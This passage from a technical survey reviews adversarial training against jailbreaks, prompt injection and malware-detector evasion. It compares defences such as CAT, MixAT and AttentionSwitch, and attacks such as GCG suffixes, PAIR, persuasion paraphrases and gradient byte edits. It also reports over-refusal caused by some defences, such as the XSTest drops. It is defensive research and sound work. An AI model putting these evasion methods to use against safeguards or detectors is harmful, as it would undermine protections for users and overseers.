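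A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations. It compares the new model's probabilities with those of the original model, as DPO does, but gives the original model the unaltered request. Xhonneux and colleagues did this because training became unstable when the original model received the altered embeddings. SecPO later used the same approach for prompt injections.

None of the three main attacks tested, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, succeeded on any of 40 harmful requests against a small Phi-3 model trained with CAPO. Fine-tuning a Gemma model in the same way but without the embedding attack gave no robustness, so the attack was responsible for the robustness. Across models, loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation rests on only four models.

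The reduction in computation is large but easy to overstate. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, needs 299 times as many passes through the network as CAPO. The difference in GPU time is closer to tenfold. R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours, and a later team needed about 13 hours on the same kind of GPU to train a model of the same size with CAT.

Latent adversarial training alters the hidden states at one or more later layers instead of the embeddings. He and colleagues made one such method less compute-intensive. The original version of latent adversarial training looked for any change that raised the loss, while a later one aimed for a particular harmful reply, as CAT does.

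### Adding paraphrases

The later team tested these methods against more attacks and found large gaps. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, also proposed a way to fill them. They reasoned that a small change to the embeddings of a request stays close to that request, while a persuasive rewording may be a long way off. MixAT therefore rewords the request first and then alters the embeddings of the new version. Its perturbation set is

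$$\{\,x' + \delta \ :\ x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where *R(x)* contains paraphrases of the request. A language model writes these using 40 persuasion strategies, such as a personal story or an appeal to research. Training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests. With probability one half, replace them with paraphrases.
2. Run a ten-step embedding search from whichever version is in the batch.
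3. Train the model to refuse the result, using a loss like CAT's that includes ordinary conversations.

To measure robustness, Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if any attack in their collection works on it:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{at least one}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{a}\ c_a(x_i)$$

where *c_a(xᵢ)* is 1 if attack *a* succeeds on request *i* and 0 if it fails. An attacker who can try several methods needs only one to work. The collection includes plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and five automated attacks. With 40 requests, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points.

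| Training of Zephyr 7B | Paraphrases (%) | PAIR (%) | GCG (%) | At least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Embedding changes only (CAT) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

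Training on embedding changes protected fairly well against suffixes but poorly against rewording, and training on paraphrases had the opposite effect. Training on both worked far better than training on either alone.

Latent training did worse than MixAT. The better of two latent-trained versions of Zephyr had an at-least-one rate of 52.5%, but it scored 22.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. A latent-trained version of Llama 3 8B released by other researchers had a rate of 40.0%, compared with 25.0% for MixAT. When Dékány and colleagues repeated the training with the public code, they got a worse rate, 67.5%.

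Small differences in these results mean little. When the team repeated the attacks on the same CAT model, PAIR succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time, and the at-least-one rate ranged from 40% to 70%. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against CAT and 40% against R2D2, whereas the table shows it succeeding more often against CAT. MixAT's advantage is too large to be noise of this kind, since its at-least-one rate stayed between 12.5% and 17.5% across repeats.

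The headline result, an at-least-one rate below 20%, holds for Zephyr, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, but the rate was 25.0% on Llama 3 8B and 52.5% on Mistral 7B. Some of the robustness comes from refusing too much. The undefended Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while the MixAT version answered only 40.0%. Three MixAT-trained Zephyr models that differed only in their random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%.

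Dékány and colleagues also trained a static version, generating all the attacks once against the original model. The at-least-one rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B. (The figures in the paper's text differ by one request out of 40.) The paraphrases come from a fixed list of strategies, so the increase was probably due mainly to the embedding changes, which no longer adapted to the model. Even an unrealistic attack seems to work better in training when it is updated as the model changes.

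Training on real suffixes still improved robustness. When one training example in ten included a GCG suffix, the at-least-one rate halved on Zephyr and fell to 15% on Llama 3 8B. But training took 16 hours instead of about two on one H200 GPU.

### Embedding changes against prompt injection

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that embedding changes did not help at all in a test where they trained Llama 3.1 8B against prompt injection with the DPO loss. They added ten extra vectors to each injected instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". A search then adjusted these vectors for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the injection. The researchers tried both step counts with the vectors in each of three positions, for a total of six configurations.

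| Attack used in training | Search steps | Injection success rate (%) | MMLU-Pro score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | – | 98.1 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text injections | – | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Vectors scattered through the injection | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

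No configuration beat training on fixed text injections. Ten steps gave more security than five in every position but lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With the vectors between sentences, that score fell from 45.2% to 25.9%, and the score on school-level mathematics fell from 83.0% to 69.7%.

The comparison favours the text-trained model because the test used fixed injections of the kind it had trained on. The same model did very badly under the genetic attack. The published comparison doesn't show whether the embedding-trained models would have done better or worse under that attack, but the loss of general ability is clear either way.

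The result is a reason not to assume that success with one kind of attack and set-up will carry over to another. It doesn't directly contradict Xhonneux and colleagues, who moved the embeddings of existing tokens by a limited distance and trained against jailbreaks.

### When a substitute works

Training on the changes that a real attack relies on seems to matter more than training on inputs that could exist. PGD produced impossible network traffic, but the feature it changed most was one that FENCE also exploited. MoEvA2's malware vectors obeyed all the rules the researchers had written down but left out the imported functions that AIMED changes, so checking that altered inputs are valid is not enough to make them useful for training.

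Synonym attacks are the easiest case because the defender can list the attacker's options and sample from them. Jailbreaks are much harder because nobody can list every way to reword a request. Embedding changes are a reasonable substitute for suffix searches on the models tested so far, but training also needs real paraphrases, and even then the results vary a lot between models.

A developer can't tell whether training on substitute attacks has worked without testing the detector on real ones. Only a test with modified files showed that the malware detector trained on PGD vectors had barely improved. Such a test takes much less time than training on real attacks throughout. At 45 seconds per file, AIMED could attack all 1,069 test programs in about 13 hours. Attacking the 1,500 retraining programs afresh on each of 150 passes, as SLEIPNIR's training schedule would require, would take about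 four months.

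## Does training against one kind of attack protect against others?

Rullo (2026) states in *Phantomware* that adversarial training works only against the pattern of changes a model saw in training. SLEIPNIR's results seem to support this, since most of its detectors did badly against attacks they hadn't trained on. But the detector trained with random rounding resisted all four of SLEIPNIR's searches, and later studies found more cases where training on one attack also protects against a different one.

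In one situation, transfer follows from the mathematics. Let *S_A(x)* be all the altered versions of an input *x* that attack *A* may produce, and *S_B(x)* all those that attack *B* may produce. If everything open to *B* is also open to *A*, then

$$S_B(x)\subseteq S_A(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \max_{x'\in S_B(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\ \leq\ \max_{x'\in S_A(x)} L(\theta,x',y)$$

A model with a low worst-case loss under *A* therefore has a low worst-case loss under *B* too. In practice, training against *A* may not protect against *B* if the search used in training is too weak to find *A*'s worst cases. If *B* can make changes that *A* can't, training on *A* doesn't guarantee any protection against *B*, but it may still help if both attacks exploit the same weakness in the model.

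### Detectors that read raw bytes

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest set of malware experiments on this question. Its detectors are neural networks that read the program file itself, byte by byte, instead of a list of features. The main one, MalConv, reads up to two megabytes. Each byte has one of 256 values, and the network looks up eight numbers for each value. Its input is a long sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, which makes it more like a language model's input than a row of yes/no features is.

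Most changes to a program's bytes would break it. Lucas and colleagues used three kinds of attack designed to keep the program working:

- Instruction replacement swaps or reorders machine instructions without changing what the program does.
- Code displacement moves blocks of code to another part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- Byte appending adds bytes at the end of the file, where the program never runs them.

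Each attack uses the network's gradient to choose changes that make the program look benign.

These attacks take far longer than flipping features. Instruction replacement took an average of 4,424 seconds per program in earlier work. One pass through the training data has 55,000 batches, each with four altered programs, so a full pass would take

$$4{,}424 \times 4 \times 55{,}000 \approx 9.7\times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 31\ \text{years}$$

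Lucas and colleagues shortened training in three ways. They stopped each training attack after one, three, five or ten rounds instead of 200, because attacks make most of their progress in the early rounds. They also fixed slow parts of the code, which cut five rounds of instruction replacement from 2,116 seconds to 132. Finally, they ran more than 140 attacks at once on 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days. Each worker fetched the latest version of the network before starting an attack, so this was adversarial training rather than retraining on old examples.

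The researchers tested the network by running each attack for up to 200 rounds on 100 malicious programs absent from its training data. An attack succeeded if it brought a program's score below the threshold at which the network wrongly flags 0.1% of benign programs. In the best configurations, training on an attack cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 5% for code displacement, from 26% to 6% for instruction replacement, and from 84% to 30% for byte appending. Training on short attacks therefore gave good protection against much longer attacks of the same kind.

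### Transfer between the three attacks

The next table shows how each form of training affected all three attacks. The rows for instruction replacement and code displacement show averages over the four limits on training rounds, which are slightly worse than the best results. The last column shows the share of unaltered malware that the network detected.

| Training | Instruction replacement (%) | Code displacement (%) | Byte appending (%) | Malware detected (%) |
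|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 90 | 84 | 96 |
| Instruction replacement | 10 | 81 | 83 | 95 |
| Code displacement | 15 | 14 | 65 | 95 |
| Byte appending | 16 | 66 | 30 | 90 |
| Random displacement | 28 | 78 | 80 | 95 |
| "Greedy" byte changes | 22 | 67 | 54 | 86 |
| All three attacks | 13 | 14 | 21 | 91 |

Training on instruction replacement gave almost no protection against byte appending and little against code displacement. Training on code displacement protected against instruction replacement nearly as well as training on that attack did, and it lowered the success rate of byte appending from 84% to 65%. Training on byte appending also helped against code displacement.

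Lucas and colleagues attribute this to a similarity between the attacks. Code displacement and byte appending change different parts of the file, but both insert blocks of bytes chosen for their effect on the network. A network that learns to give such blocks less weight should resist both attacks.

Their results with different numbers of rounds support this. The first round of code displacement mostly moves code, and later rounds optimize the bytes that fill the gaps. Byte appending succeeded 79% of the time after training on one round and 55% of the time after training on ten. Training on 5.5 times as many batches made less difference, lowering the rate from 72% to 65%, so the content of the altered programs seems to have mattered more than their number.

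Training on random changes was a poor substitute for training on gradient-guided ones. Training on random code displacement lowered that attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, while five rounds of training on gradient-guided displacement lowered it to 13%. Training on randomly appended bytes lowered the success rate of the byte-appending attack only from 84% to 79%, and training on random instruction replacement had no effect. Ivgi and Berant got much better results with random synonym swaps, probably because a text has far fewer possible synonym swaps than a program has possible changes. Using random changes also saved little time, since the guided versions of code displacement and byte appending took at most 20% longer.

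The "Greedy" training in the table draws on research into other kinds of discrete data, including work on text by Yang and colleagues (2020). This method finds the bytes that most influence the network's output and replaces them with values that raise the loss. The resulting file usually won't run, so an attacker couldn't use it. Training on these files still reduced the success of all three real attacks, none of which were used in training. This is probably because the network learned not to depend on a few influential bytes.

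This protection came with a large loss of detection. When Greedy training changed 1% of each file, the network caught 86% of unaltered malware, down from 96%. Changing 3% or 5% lowered accuracy further and made the real attacks more successful. Byte appending reduced detection even more. Training on files that had grown by up to 5% cut it to 17%, and all three attacks then succeeded 94% of the time. A network that confuses malware with benign programs needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, which makes it easier to evade.

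Training on all three attacks together gave the best overall protection. Against the combined network, code displacement succeeded 14% of the time, instruction replacement 13% and byte appending 21%. Ten rounds of training on a single attack reduced the success rate further for code displacement, to 9%, and for instruction replacement, to 7%. But the combined network resisted byte appending better than the network trained on byte appending alone, probably because training on code displacement also helped it handle inserted bytes.

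Lucas and colleagues also tested the combined network against a mixture of changes from another research group, such as renaming and adding sections of the file. These succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 77% against the original network. The protection partly transferred, but some of the changes add bytes to the file, so they may have somewhat resembled the attacks used in training.

### Attacks with little in common

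Training against one kind of attack gave almost no protection against others in a detector designed to adapt as malware changes. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a network that reads each program as an image. They retrained it for each month on a fixed collection of older programs and 500 newer ones.

The two attacks tested, PGD and MalGuise, are very different. PGD has full access to the network and changes every pixel of its input image by a small amount. MalGuise has access only to the detector's score and edits the program file, mainly by rerouting function calls. Without a defence, PGD succeeded 100% of the time and MalGuise 12.9% of the time.

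Training on MalGuise lowered its success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% but left PGD's at 100%. Training on PGD worked well against PGD, which succeeded 3.2% of the time in one version, but did not consistently help against MalGuise. Across six versions of PGD training, MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time. Results varied so much from month to month that these small differences from 12.9% mean little.

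Li and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the shape of the changes. PGD makes tiny changes everywhere, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. Neither attack can produce the other's images, and they don't seem to exploit a common weakness the way code displacement and byte appending do.

The experiment is less conclusive than it looks, for several reasons:

- MalGuise rarely worked against the undefended detector, which left little room for PGD training to improve matters.
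- The researchers generated the MalGuise examples in advance, against the undefended detector, but ran PGD afresh at every training step. The comparison therefore mixes a difference between attacks with a difference between adversarial retraining and adversarial training.
- PGD's images need not correspond to any working program, so a 100% success rate doesn't mean that an attacker could evade the detector every time in practice.

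Li and colleagues also found limited transfer from small changes to larger ones of the same kind. A network trained on PGD changes of at most 2/255 of the pixel range failed 75.9% of the time when PGD could make changes four times as large. Training on the larger changes lowered that rate to 12.1%. Lucas and colleagues found better transfer for code displacement. Across growth limits of 1%, 3% and 5%, the attack succeeded 20% of the time against a detector trained on files that grew by at most 1%, and 16% of the time against one trained on all three limits. Whether training on a weak attack stops a stronger version therefore has to be tested for each kind of attack.

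Both teams suggest running several detectors, each trained on a different attack. Li and colleagues would flag a program if any detector did. An attacker would then have to fool all of them, and no single network would need to resist every attack. But false alarms from the separate detectors add up, and neither team tested such a system.

### More varied attacks

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) reported much better transfer. The study gave two attackers the same set of allowed changes, so the attackers differed only in how they chose among those changes.

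Both attackers add fragments of code from benign Android apps to a malicious app, choosing from 3,143 fragments in the main training experiment. APG, from Pierazzi and colleagues, greedily picks the fragments that contribute most to a benign score. REPLICANT is a neural network that learns by trial and error which fragment to add next, receiving a reward whenever a fragment makes the detector less confident that the app is malware.

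The researchers hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new REPLICANT attacker against the current detector and saved every app that evaded the detector during that training, not just those the finished attacker produced. They added these apps to the training data and retrained the detector. They then repeated the process with APG as the attacker. The table shows the average success rates after the last round, when both attackers had full access to the detector.

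| Detectors trained on | APG (%) | REPLICANT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6 | 62.4 |
| REPLICANT | 16.3 | 9.9 |

Training on REPLICANT protected detectors against APG better than training on APG did, but REPLICANT still evaded the APG-trained detectors most of the time.

McFadden and colleagues explain the difference by coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible attacks the training examples include. APG always makes the same choice in the same situation, so against a given detector it keeps using a small group of fragments. The detector can learn to discount those fragments without getting better at handling the rest. An attacker who adds only two fragments can still choose from about 4.9 million pairs. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, including poor ones, and the detector trains on all those that work.

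Rullo similarly says that attack methods in general tend to produce less varied examples when they keep only the most effective change at each step. SLEIPNIR's results also fit this pattern, because random rounding produced the most varied examples and the broadest protection.

The study's results on a linear detector give further support. After 15 rounds of training on APG, both attackers still succeeded about 100% of the time, whereas training on REPLICANT cut both rates to about 10%. A weak search is unlikely to explain why training on APG failed, because a greedy attacker should find something close to the best attack on a linear detector. It seems more likely that the training removed one good attack at a time and left many others.

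The benefit didn't extend to another detector, HCC, against which APG succeeded 51.2% of the time after training on REPLICANT and 46.6% after training on APG. REPLICANT may have supplied more examples as well as more varied ones, so it's hard to say how much of the overall gain came from variety. Training on REPLICANT also made the detectors slightly worse at ordinary detection in their first month of use. Their average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell from 80.4 to 74.8, compared with 77.3 after training on APG.

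Adversarial training made detectors good at handling new combinations of familiar fragments, but it barely helped them with new fragments. In a separate experiment, McFadden and colleagues removed half of the fragments before training. When the attacker had only the remaining half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on it. When the attacker regained the other half, the rate rose to 91.3%.

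This suggests a more precise rule than Rullo's. Training can protect against a new search if the training examples cover the allowed changes widely. It protects against new kinds of change only when they exploit something the model has already learned to discount, such as blocks of optimized bytes. Rullo also cites a study by Zainab and colleagues in which hardening helped against some attacks but did not consistently protect against diverse ones. We would expect such mixed results if transfer depends on how the attacks are related.

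Later training can also weaken the protection. McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors monthly on new apps, without attacking those apps first. These updates raised the success rate of a fixed REPLICANT attacker with full access from 0.1% to 19.4%. When each update included newly attacked apps, the rate was 0.6%, and accuracy on ordinary apps was almost the same as with standard updates.

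### Suffixes, paraphrases and human-written jailbreaks

Language models trained on attacks found by search show a similar pattern. R2D2 resisted suffix attacks but often failed against reworded requests. The changes a suffix attack can make don't include those a paraphrase can make, or vice versa, because a suffix is added to the original request while a paraphrase replaces it. MixAT's combined training gave broader protection, as combined training did for the raw-byte detectors.

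*ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that doesn't fit this pattern. It protected language models against nine kinds of attack after training on only 15 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. In one version, none of the harmful training requests contained a jailbreak, and the models still rejected 96.4% of the test attacks.

AttentionSwitch leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. It adjusts some of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. At each token of the prompt, it multiplies the output of a selected head by

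$$\alpha = \exp\left[\lambda \tanh\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^{\top}w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

where *q̃* is a vector that the head computes for that token, *d* is the length of the vector, and *w* and *b* are learned. Obidov and colleagues set *λ* to log 5, so the multiplier lies between one fifth and five. A head can therefore become weaker or stronger, depending on the prompt. Training also chooses which 20% of the heads to adjust.

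This training makes refusals more likely on the harmful requests and the original model's answers more likely on the harmless ones. It isn't adversarial training, because it lacks the inner maximization of the min-max objective. It defines no perturbation set and doesn't search for a harmful change to the prompt.

Obidov and colleagues also trained versions on 15 human-written jailbreaks, on 15 GCG suffixes, and on five examples of each kind. They tested five models with 235 prompts per attack. The table gives average attack success rates, calculated from the published rejection rates.

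| Harmful training prompts | Plain requests (%) | Human-written jailbreaks (%) | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | All nine attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.6 | 42.8 | 30.5 | 51.1 | 28.8 |
| 15 plain requests | 0.7 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 15 GCG suffixes | 0.9 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Five of each | 0.3 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

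Training on any one kind of prompt protected against all the others, and mixing kinds had no obvious benefit. The models trained on five prompts of each kind did worse against human-written jailbreaks than those trained only on plain requests, though with so few training examples this could be chance.

The 15 plain requests cover none of the jailbreaks, so the coverage argument can't explain these results. A better explanation may be that the models could already refuse. They rejected 71.2% of the attacks without any defence, and the refusals used in training came from their own earlier behaviour. AttentionSwitch probably strengthens a response that every jailbreak has to suppress. If so, it works for much the same reason that training on displaced code helped with appended bytes, because the attacks exploit the same weakness. Obidov and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

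The undefended models already rejected some of the attacks, so the 96.4% rejection rate means the defence stopped about seven in eight of those that would otherwise have worked, which is good but less dramatic. The test prompts also weren't optimized against the defended models, and average rejection fell to 85.2% when they were.

Refusing too much doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high rejection rate. The models trained on plain requests gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 99.1% for the undefended models. They refused 10.3% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 8.6%.

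When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on the mixed set of 30 prompts, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks, almost the same as AttentionSwitch, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of harmless prompts, far fewer than AttentionSwitch. A model can therefore seem to have learned to resist new kinds of attack when it has only started refusing most prompts, just as a malware detector could stop every attack by flagging every program.

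Xhonneux and colleagues, by contrast, got no robustness when they fine-tuned a Gemma model without attacking its embeddings. The two studies differ in models, training data and tests, and AttentionSwitch changes far fewer numbers than fine-tuning does. AttentionSwitch's success therefore doesn't show that plain harmful requests are enough for other methods.

### Persuasion over several messages

All nine attacks in the AttentionSwitch study put the whole request into one prompt. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages, each of which may look harmless by itself. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreaks and defences, measured how evenly each attack's success was spread across models. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, had one of the most even spreads, so its success doesn't depend on a flaw in one or two models. This measure doesn't show whether training on other attacks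 would stop it.

Training on suffixes and single-prompt paraphrases should help little against multi-turn attacks if coverage is what matters, because these examples don't cover the ways a conversation can develop. AttentionSwitch might do better if the model still recognises the harmful aim by the final message, but it may have little to strengthen if no message reveals that aim clearly. One could test this directly by training one model on single prompts and another on conversations, then attacking each model in both ways.

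## What happened when the hardened models met stronger attacks?

A weak attack can make a model look robust, so researchers have retested hardened models with stronger ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested eight Android malware detectors this way, seven of which had some defence. With no limit on how many features it could change, their attack evaded each detector more than 94% of the time.

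Three of the eight models had gone through adversarial training. One used random rounding, the SLEIPNIR method that had kept evasion rates at or below 7.0% against the four attacks in its own study. Another trained on a mixture of attacks, using whichever altered version of each app had the highest loss. The third was PAD-SMA, which had the best published results.

### PAD-SMA

In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) combined a malware classifier with a second network, called an adversary detector, that scores how unusual an app's features look. If the classifier labels an app benign but the detector flags it, the system can set the app aside for further analysis or treat it as malware. The researchers trained both networks on malware altered by a mixture of gradient attacks.

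They also tried to make the inner maximization easier to solve. An attacker who knows about both networks looks for a vector *x′* that maximizes

$$F(x') - \lambda\,\psi(x')$$

where *F* is the malware detector's loss, *ψ* is the adversary detector's score, and *λ* sets how much weight the score gets. Li, Cui and colleagues built the adversary detector so that *ψ* is convex, which makes −*λψ* concave. If the malware detector is smooth and *λ* is large enough, the whole expression is concave and a gradient search can't get stuck on a minor peak. This applies to the continuous relaxation, however, and rounding can still spoil a good solution.

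On Malscan, a collection of Android apps, PAD-SMA stayed at least 83.45% accurate under each of 27 attacks. The researchers noted one exception, a mimicry attack that can try imitating ten different benign apps.

### A better search and better rounding

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also used Malscan, with 10,000 yes/no features per app. Their attack starts with a continuous relaxation and lowers

$$L(x+\delta) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

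where *L* is low when the app looks benign to the detector and unremarkable to any adversary detector, *δᵢ* is the change to feature *i*, *d* is the number of features, and *σ* is a small constant. The sum is roughly the number of changed features. If *σ* is 0.01, for example, moving a feature by 0.5 adds 0.96 to the sum and moving it all the way to 1 adds 0.99. The search therefore favours a few large changes over many small ones.

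The new method also rounds differently. It ranks the features by how far the relaxed solution moved them, changes the top one fully, and runs the detector. It continues down the list until the detector classifies the app as benign. Rounding at 0.5 can fail to change the app at all. If the relaxed solution moved three absent features to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, for example, rounding would return the original app. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when rounding undid every change to a malicious program.

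To measure the effect of rounding alone, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi rounded the solutions of an older attack, Carlini–Wagner, in different ways while keeping the trained detectors and the relaxed attack the same.

| Attack success rate (%) | New rounding | Next-best rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.00 | 49.45 |
| Random-rounding training | 68.36 | 26.10 |
| Mixture training | 65.37 | 37.18 |
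| PAD-SMA | 36.82 | 8.25 |

Even the undefended detector seems to stop half the attacks when they use the next-best rounding. The Carlini–Wagner attack is an extreme case because it makes many small changes, which round badly. Another attack already tends to make few changes, and better rounding raised its success rate against the detector trained with random rounding only from 78.64% to 85.95%.

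The next table shows the results of the full new attack and the share of benign apps that each detector flagged. Here, any app that PAD-SMA's adversary detector flags counts as malware.

| Detector | At most 10 changes (%) | At most 50 changes (%) | No limit (%) | Median changes | Benign apps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 | 3.13 |
| Random-rounding training | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 | 6.45 |
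| Mixture training | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 | 9.61 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 | 10.43 |

The new attack accounts for only part of the large gap between 16.55% and PAD-SMA's 94.56%. In the re-test, one version of PGD, a method PAD-SMA's designers already knew, succeeded 79.90% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran each gradient attack for 10,000 steps, tuned it to the detector and used the new rounding. They criticise earlier evaluations for running few steps with the same settings for every defence. Mimicry, which uses no gradients, succeeded 67.20% of the time.

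The best detector also depends on the test. Mixture training did best when the attacker could make 10 or 50 changes, and PAD-SMA was slightly ahead when there was no limit. Mixture training looked far better than PAD-SMA under another version of PGD, which succeeded 32.76% of the time against mixture training and 69.14% of the time against PAD-SMA.

Adversarial training still made a large difference when attackers could make only a few changes. The study included four malware detectors that had an adversary detector but no adversarial training, and ten changes were enough to evade each of them more than 91% of the time.

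The attacker's knowledge mattered even more for PAD-SMA. When the attack ignored the adversary detector, it fooled the malware detector on every app, but the adversary detector caught nearly all of them, so the attack succeeded only 3.32% of the time. An adaptive attack that accounted for both networks succeeded 94.56% of the time.

### From feature vectors to real apps

SLEIPNIR's attacker could only add features, whereas the new attack can also remove them. Its rounding step sets a feature to 0 if the relaxed search lowered it and the feature's bounds allow it. Li, Cui and colleagues also describe an attack that adds and removes features while keeping the malware working. An attacker can sometimes remove a feature without removing a function, for example by renaming some parts of an app.

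The published success rates don't separate additions from removals, so some of the 99.45% against random-rounding training may come from removals, which SLEIPNIR's original perturbation set excluded. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the original training failed against the additions it was designed to resist. However, Verwer and colleagues had already shown that a better search using only additions could evade a detector trained with random rounding 63.6% of the time.

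If an attacker could add and remove any feature, they could give a malicious app exactly the same vector as a benign one, and any detector would have to label both the same. The bounds rule out the most extreme cases, but when the number of changes is unlimited, a high attack success rate may still reflect the limits of the features as much as a weakness in the training.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested vectors without building apps. If no permitted vector evades a detector, no app with a permitted vector can either. But a vector that evades the detector may not match any working app, so the 94.56% is not an estimate of how often real malware would get past PAD-SMA.

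Li, Cui and colleagues compared PAD-SMA with commercial scanners on realistic altered malware. PAD-SMA did better than Symantec, about as well as Microsoft, and worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The comparison put PAD-SMA at a disadvantage, because the attacker knew its features but not the scanners' features.

### Four mistakes in testing

Bostani and colleagues looked for more general reasons why robustness results mislead. Using their framework, Rubik, they trained over 1,000 Android detectors, varying the data, features, detector type and training attack, and identified four questionable assumptions.

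One is that accuracy under attack shows how much the training helped. A detector may have resisted the attack before any hardening, so they propose measuring relative robustness:

$$R_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}\times 100$$

where *R_h* is the hardened detector's accuracy under attack and *R_v* is that of the ordinary version. If training raises accuracy from 10% to 55%, it removes half of the failures, and so does an increase from 60% to 80%. Both score 50. A defender choosing which detector to deploy would still prefer the one at 80%.

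An attacker with full knowledge of the detector is not always the worst case, though researchers also tend to assume it is. Bostani and colleagues compared PK-Greedy, which has full knowledge, with EvadeDroid, which has none. EvadeDroid usually did better against neural networks trained on PGD. The two attacks make different changes to the app, and knowing the detector's weights doesn't help an attacker who is restricted to less useful changes. In one experiment, training a network on PK-Greedy raised its robust accuracy by 63.6% against PK-Greedy but by 0.3% against EvadeDroid.

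Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing random seeds instead of repeating experiments, because repetition is too slow for large studies and doesn't remove all randomness. Fixing the seeds makes a result reproducible, but it doesn't show whether another seed would have given a different result. Some of their own results suggest that it might. When they trained a decision tree with limits of 50, 55 and 60 changes, its accuracy under PK-Greedy was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2% respectively. If the limit has a smooth effect, it is unlikely to produce such a dip, and testing several seeds at each limit would help show whether the dip was due to chance.

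Altered malware is realistic only if it still works and its changes survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused manifest entries. The last assumption leaves out the second condition, which Bostani and colleagues say PAD's altered apps, among others, may not meet. Because an attack may rely on changes that a simple filter would delete, ignoring this condition can make detectors look too fragile, whereas weak searches make them look too robust.

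### Gmail's file-type classifier

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) shows how a stronger attack can matter in a deployed system. The researchers attacked Magika, a network that helps Gmail identify each attachment's type. Gmail uses the type to choose a specialised scanner, because running every scanner on every file would take too long. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that can't recognise PDF malware.

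Magika reads 1,536 bytes from the start, middle and end of a file. Google had published the same weights that Gmail was using, so anyone had white-box access. The researchers adapted greedy coordinate gradient, a token search developed to attack chatbots, to replace bytes that can change without making a file invalid. By changing 13 bytes, they fooled Magika 90% of the time on seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to their own account, although this required getting around other checks.

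The researchers then tried adversarial training with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 changed bytes. This helped against attacks within the training budget, but attacks with more changes soon succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte budget and below 90% with the 15-byte budget. Gmail handles so many files that even a small drop affects millions of users, so they did not pursue the method further.

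This was a limited test of adversarial training. The researchers generated new altered files for every batch, but they always attacked the published model instead of the private one they were training. They never searched for the private model's own weaknesses, so in this respect the procedure was closer to adversarial retraining.

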